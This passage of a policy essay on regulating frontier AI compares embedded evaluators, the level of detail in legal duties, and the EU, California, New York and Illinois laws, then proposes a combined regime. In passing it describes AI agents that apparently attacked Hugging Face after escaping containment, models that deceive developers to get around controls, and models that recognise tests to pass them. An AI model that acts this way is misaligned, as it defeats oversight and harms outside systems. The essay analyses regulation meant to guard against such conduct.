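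Embedded evaluators could see what a company does between releases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently posts at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Placing six evaluators at each of five AI developers would take 30 people, about as many as CAISI employs. The assessors now working at OpenAI depend on a contract with the company for their access, but a law could give evaluators the right to read internal messages and speak to any employee. Embedded evaluators might come to share the company's outlook, and no one would have to act on the dangers they report.

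Combining these three duties would give a regulator much of the information in a safety case, and some that a developer would leave out. For most models, it is therefore doubtful that lighter rules would protect the public much less than requiring safety cases would. They are more likely to fall short for releases that nobody can reverse, because someone has to decide beforehand whether the evidence is good enough. Embedded evaluators would also help with the shortage of reviewers, because after a year or two inside a developer they would know which of its claims to doubt.

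## Choosing a style for each legal duty

One law can combine safety cases, audits, published reports and embedded evaluators, so a legislature doesn't have to pick a single style for a whole regime. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) already mixes styles. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is a prescriptive duty. The largest developers must also write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is process regulation. The drafter has to choose a style for each duty and then decide how much detail to specify.

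### How specific a duty should be

Coglianese and Lazer's two factors help with the choice of style. For the amount of detail, Schuett and colleagues offer two sets of four questions. The first set establishes how specific a duty should be at most:

1. How well do people understand the risks?
2. Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
3. How important is it that firms know in advance what the law requires?
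4. How well do firms' own incentives match the aim of the rule?

A specific rule can make sense for a familiar risk with a known remedy, especially if firms need certainty. The fourth question, whether firms gain from neglecting safety, is harder to use. If they do, a regulator has reason to spell out what they must do or watch them closely. But Schuett and colleagues concede that such firms may also exploit loopholes in a specific rule, so bad incentives don't clearly favour either approach for frontier AI.

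The second set of questions is about whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. The questions are who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, whose incentives match the public's, and whether each body can oversee the ones below it. A standards body full of AI companies' employees might know the most and still write a weak standard. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the power to decide whether following the standard counts as obeying the law.

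Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Low | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find faults) | Low | The science is young, and developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
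| Reporting information about models | High | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including model weights | Middle | National security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are poorly understood |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | High for ordinary software, lower for models | Software companies already run such schemes, but nobody may know how to fix a flaw in a model |
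| Labels that identify AI-generated material | Fairly high | Standards bodies can adapt existing standards |
| Research on AI risks | Low | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checking training data | Low | Nobody knows all the risks a dataset might pose |

They call their framework coarse and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. The government's list was fairly detailed, which could have biased the results towards specific rules, so they described each practice as abstractly as they could. Five of the nine still came out low. They made these judgements in 2024, and the faults that OpenAI has since found in two coding benchmarks support their caution about evaluations.

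A duty written as a performance standard can specify the result exactly and leave the method open. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and let the developer choose the technique. The objective can be as specific as the available test allows.

### What the laws require at the end of 2026

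The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security sets out the details. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are separate, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

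Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). That act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some of the Illinois duties, including the annual audit, start only in 2028. In the state Senate's version of the bill, the duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028.

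The three states use the same basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Duty | Style | Evidence of compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks | Process | Test records; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
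| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | Prescriptive | A report on time; the Code's deadlines run from 2 to 15 days | The same |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Process | The framework, and whether the company's practice matches it | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Prescriptive | A report on time | The same |
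| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risks from internal use every quarter | Process | The framework and the summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Prescriptive | A report on time | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risks from internal use regularly | Process | The framework, the summaries and the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
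| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Prescriptive, as a check on a process duty | A signed audit report | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Prescriptive | A report on time | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (Senate version) | Prescriptive | The form and the payment | $1,000 a day |

None of these laws sets a performance standard for the safety of a model. They require developers to manage risk and to report, but do not define an acceptable result.

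How much the reporting deadlines require depends on what counts as an incident. In the Illinois Senate's version, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model, it would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have counted as a loss of control either, because that category also requires an injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and lawyers could still be disputing that long after the 72-hour deadline. The EU's Code is better on this point. It expects a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

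The American penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. Under the AI Act, a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum in New York or Illinois for one repeated violation. The penalty model implies that a developer that would lose $40 million by carrying out its plan might prefer to pay the American fine. Fines for several violations could add up, and a state lawsuit would embarrass the company, but a legislature shouldn't rely on embarrassment to make developers pay for expensive controls.

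### How near these laws come to a safety-case regime

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that follows it must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not release a model that fails its own criteria. In its report on each model, the company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These requirements cover most of a safety case, but the company sets the acceptable level of risk itself, and the AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before release. The Office can demand changes or have the model withdrawn after release, which is too late if the company has published the weights.

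The American laws are further away because they don't require developers to argue that a particular model is safe enough. In Illinois, a framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before release or extensive internal use. The Senate's version defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues specified both severity and probability.

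Illinois also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence only in form. The statement contains just the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so it would give officials no reason to stop a dangerous model.

The most important addition in Illinois is the annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two states' laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the usual reliance on developers' own documents. In the Senate's version, the auditor can read everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor,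 so the conflict of interest remains, though the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. A company that follows a weak framework can therefore pass. The state receives only a redacted copy of the report, so its lawyers may know less about the company than the auditor does. Britain's offshore regulator, by contrast, reads the whole safety case and questions the operator about it.

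New York is building its capacity to review frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office examine companies' frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Better reviewers would make weak frameworks easier to spot, but officials would still need legal grounds to reject them.

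Two California bills from 2025 would have relied more on private reviewers. Under SB 813, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version offered developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. This protection would have encouraged developers to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, making them easier to hold to account.

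In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). These are all process commitments, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

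All four laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover a company regardless of which models it trains. American law often regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

Critics also object that compute thresholds are hard to administer, in addition to becoming outdated. Two states could set the same threshold but count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Developers could adjust their training to stay just under the threshold, and officials would spend their time auditing compute instead of safety. Illinois has settled one question about what to count by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The Senate's version doesn't say whether to count the compute that a developer uses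 to generate training data.

A law could instead name the dangerous property, for example by covering any model with a strong tendency to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about how to recognise such properties, and that the properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They think one of the main purposes of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government learn about these risks, which a law couldn't do if it applied only after someone had proved a model dangerous.

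They also criticise rules that target uses of AI. These rules apply to businesses that use a model, and the cost of complying may put those businesses off AI, which hurts developers too. They would also fail to cover dangers that arise before anyone outside the developer uses the model.

A company-based law can address stolen secrets and sabotage by employees, and it can also require tests of individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties the law should impose, so their proposal is compatible with anything from annual reports to safety cases.

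The main weakness of a spending test is that a small company might train a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that a larger one has published. A legislature could also cover any company whose model scores above a set level on an independent capability test. The capability test would miss some models, but it would be needed only for the few that the spending test had missed.

The American laws already depend partly on the company, through the $500 million revenue test, but they keep the compute threshold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, OpenAI wouldn't have had to publish a transparency report on GPT-5 under these laws, even if a different model had made the company a frontier developer. Dropping the compute threshold for companies that spend heavily on AI research would fix this.

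### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning with principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level, and moving towards rules later. This advice depends on several assumptions. Some are easy to accept, such as that many safety practices are still immature and that developers are well placed to improve them. A more doubtful one is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues argue that judging is much easier and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. Judging is probably easier when a plan is bad, but an agency short of reviewers may be unable to tell an adequate plan from a good one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if one of their assumptions is wrong.

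Critics worry that vague duties favour established companies. A developer with a large legal department and years of meetings with officials can find out what "acceptable" means, while a newcomer has to guess. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can handle the uncertainty because they are worth billions and there are only a handful of them. That argument works for today's leaders, but it is weaker for a company that crosses the threshold in 2028 and finds that officials and its rivals have settled the meaning of the law in private. However, specific rules can also favour established companies, especially if those companies help to write them. Publishing the regulator's decisions, with reasons, would help newcomers more than replacing every principle with a rule.

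The objection that principles are hard to enforce is stronger. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the law requires only that the developer keep risk to an acceptable level. The regulator would have to prove that the risk was unacceptable before the break-in, and the developer could reply that nobody had told it where the limit was.

California, New York and Illinois partly avoid this problem by making each developer write its own framework and penalising it for departing from it. A court can check whether the company kept a specific promise. But a cautious company that makes 50 precise promises has far more ways to break the law than a careless one that only promises to "take appropriate steps". The developer can also weaken its framework. The Illinois Senate's version only requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic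 could still have dropped its pledge to pause development. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring every framework to include certain commitments, such as naming a person who can shut down an agent at any hour.

Principles may also never turn into rules, because officials are busy and every specific rule gives somebody a reason to object. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards goals. Schuett and colleagues point out that its first regulators knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which is a reason to begin with principles but also to doubt that regulators will soon be able to write good rules. In British nuclear regulation, guidance did harden into rules, but through inspectors' habits rather than a deliberate decision.

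A law can prevent both drift and delay by setting dates. The Illinois Senate's version requires an annual report, starting in January 2029, in which officials can recommend changes to the law. A stronger version would require the regulator to review each principle every two years and either write a rule for it or explain publicly why it is still too early.

### A combined design

Suppose a legislature covers every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and uses a capability test as a backstop to decide which smaller companies to cover. It could then choose prescriptive, performance-based or process regulation for each duty, depending on which suits that duty.

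| Duty | Style | What would justify changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased models with two-step logins, restricted access and records of copying | Prescriptive | Several developers need exemptions, or attackers keep getting past companies that comply: add a process duty |
| Report within 72 hours any theft of weights, or any agent that gets into outside systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt | Prescriptive | Victims or employees keep revealing incidents that developers missed: add a process duty to look for them |
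| Refuse a minimum share of dangerous requests, while still answering most legitimate ones | Performance-based | Models recognise the test, or scores improve while known misuse doesn't fall: rely on process |
| Write, follow and update a plan for containing agents | Process | One method works for every developer through several generations of models: prescribe it |
| Get a safety case accepted before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities | Process, with pre-approval | Reviewers keep accepting the same argument for the same kind of model: turn its conditions into rules |

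The first three duties would always apply. A developer would also need a basic containment plan from the start. The law could add more demanding duties, such as an outside review of the plan and evaluators inside the company, after any one of three measurable triggers: a high score on a dangerous-capability test, a large share of the company's code changes made by agents without human review, or a reportable incident.

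Suppose each of the three triggers has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous model, which needs the extra duties, and a 10% chance of flagging a harmless one, which doesn't. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of the dangerous models (0.3³), while at least one flags about 27% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9³). With 20 harmless models a year, five or six would get an unnecessary review. That error rate seems reasonable when a trigger only means more scrutiny, though it would be a serious problem if a trigger meant a ban.

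But if the triggers all fail on the same models, they miss 30%, as many as a single trigger would, so the legislature should choose triggers that rely on different evidence. A model might do badly on a test because it recognised the test, but the company's records would still show how much unreviewed code the model had written.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how these duties would work together. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so it would have had to report it by 23 July. The report would have triggered an outside review of its containment plan, and the reviewers could have asked why supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages. The regulator could then have warned other developers to check for the same fault. Only a good enough basic plan would have prevented the first attack, but the report, review and warning could have made a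 second one less likely.

Developers would supply much of the evidence for changing a duty's style and would have an interest in the result. A company that disliked a security rule could ask for exemptions until the rule looked unworkable. The regulator should compare what developers tell it with evidence they don't control, such as reports from victims, attempted break-ins by the regulator's own testers and results that outside evaluators have replicated. When the possible harm is irreversible, it should also be slower to relax a duty than to tighten one, because it could correct an unnecessary precaution at the next review.
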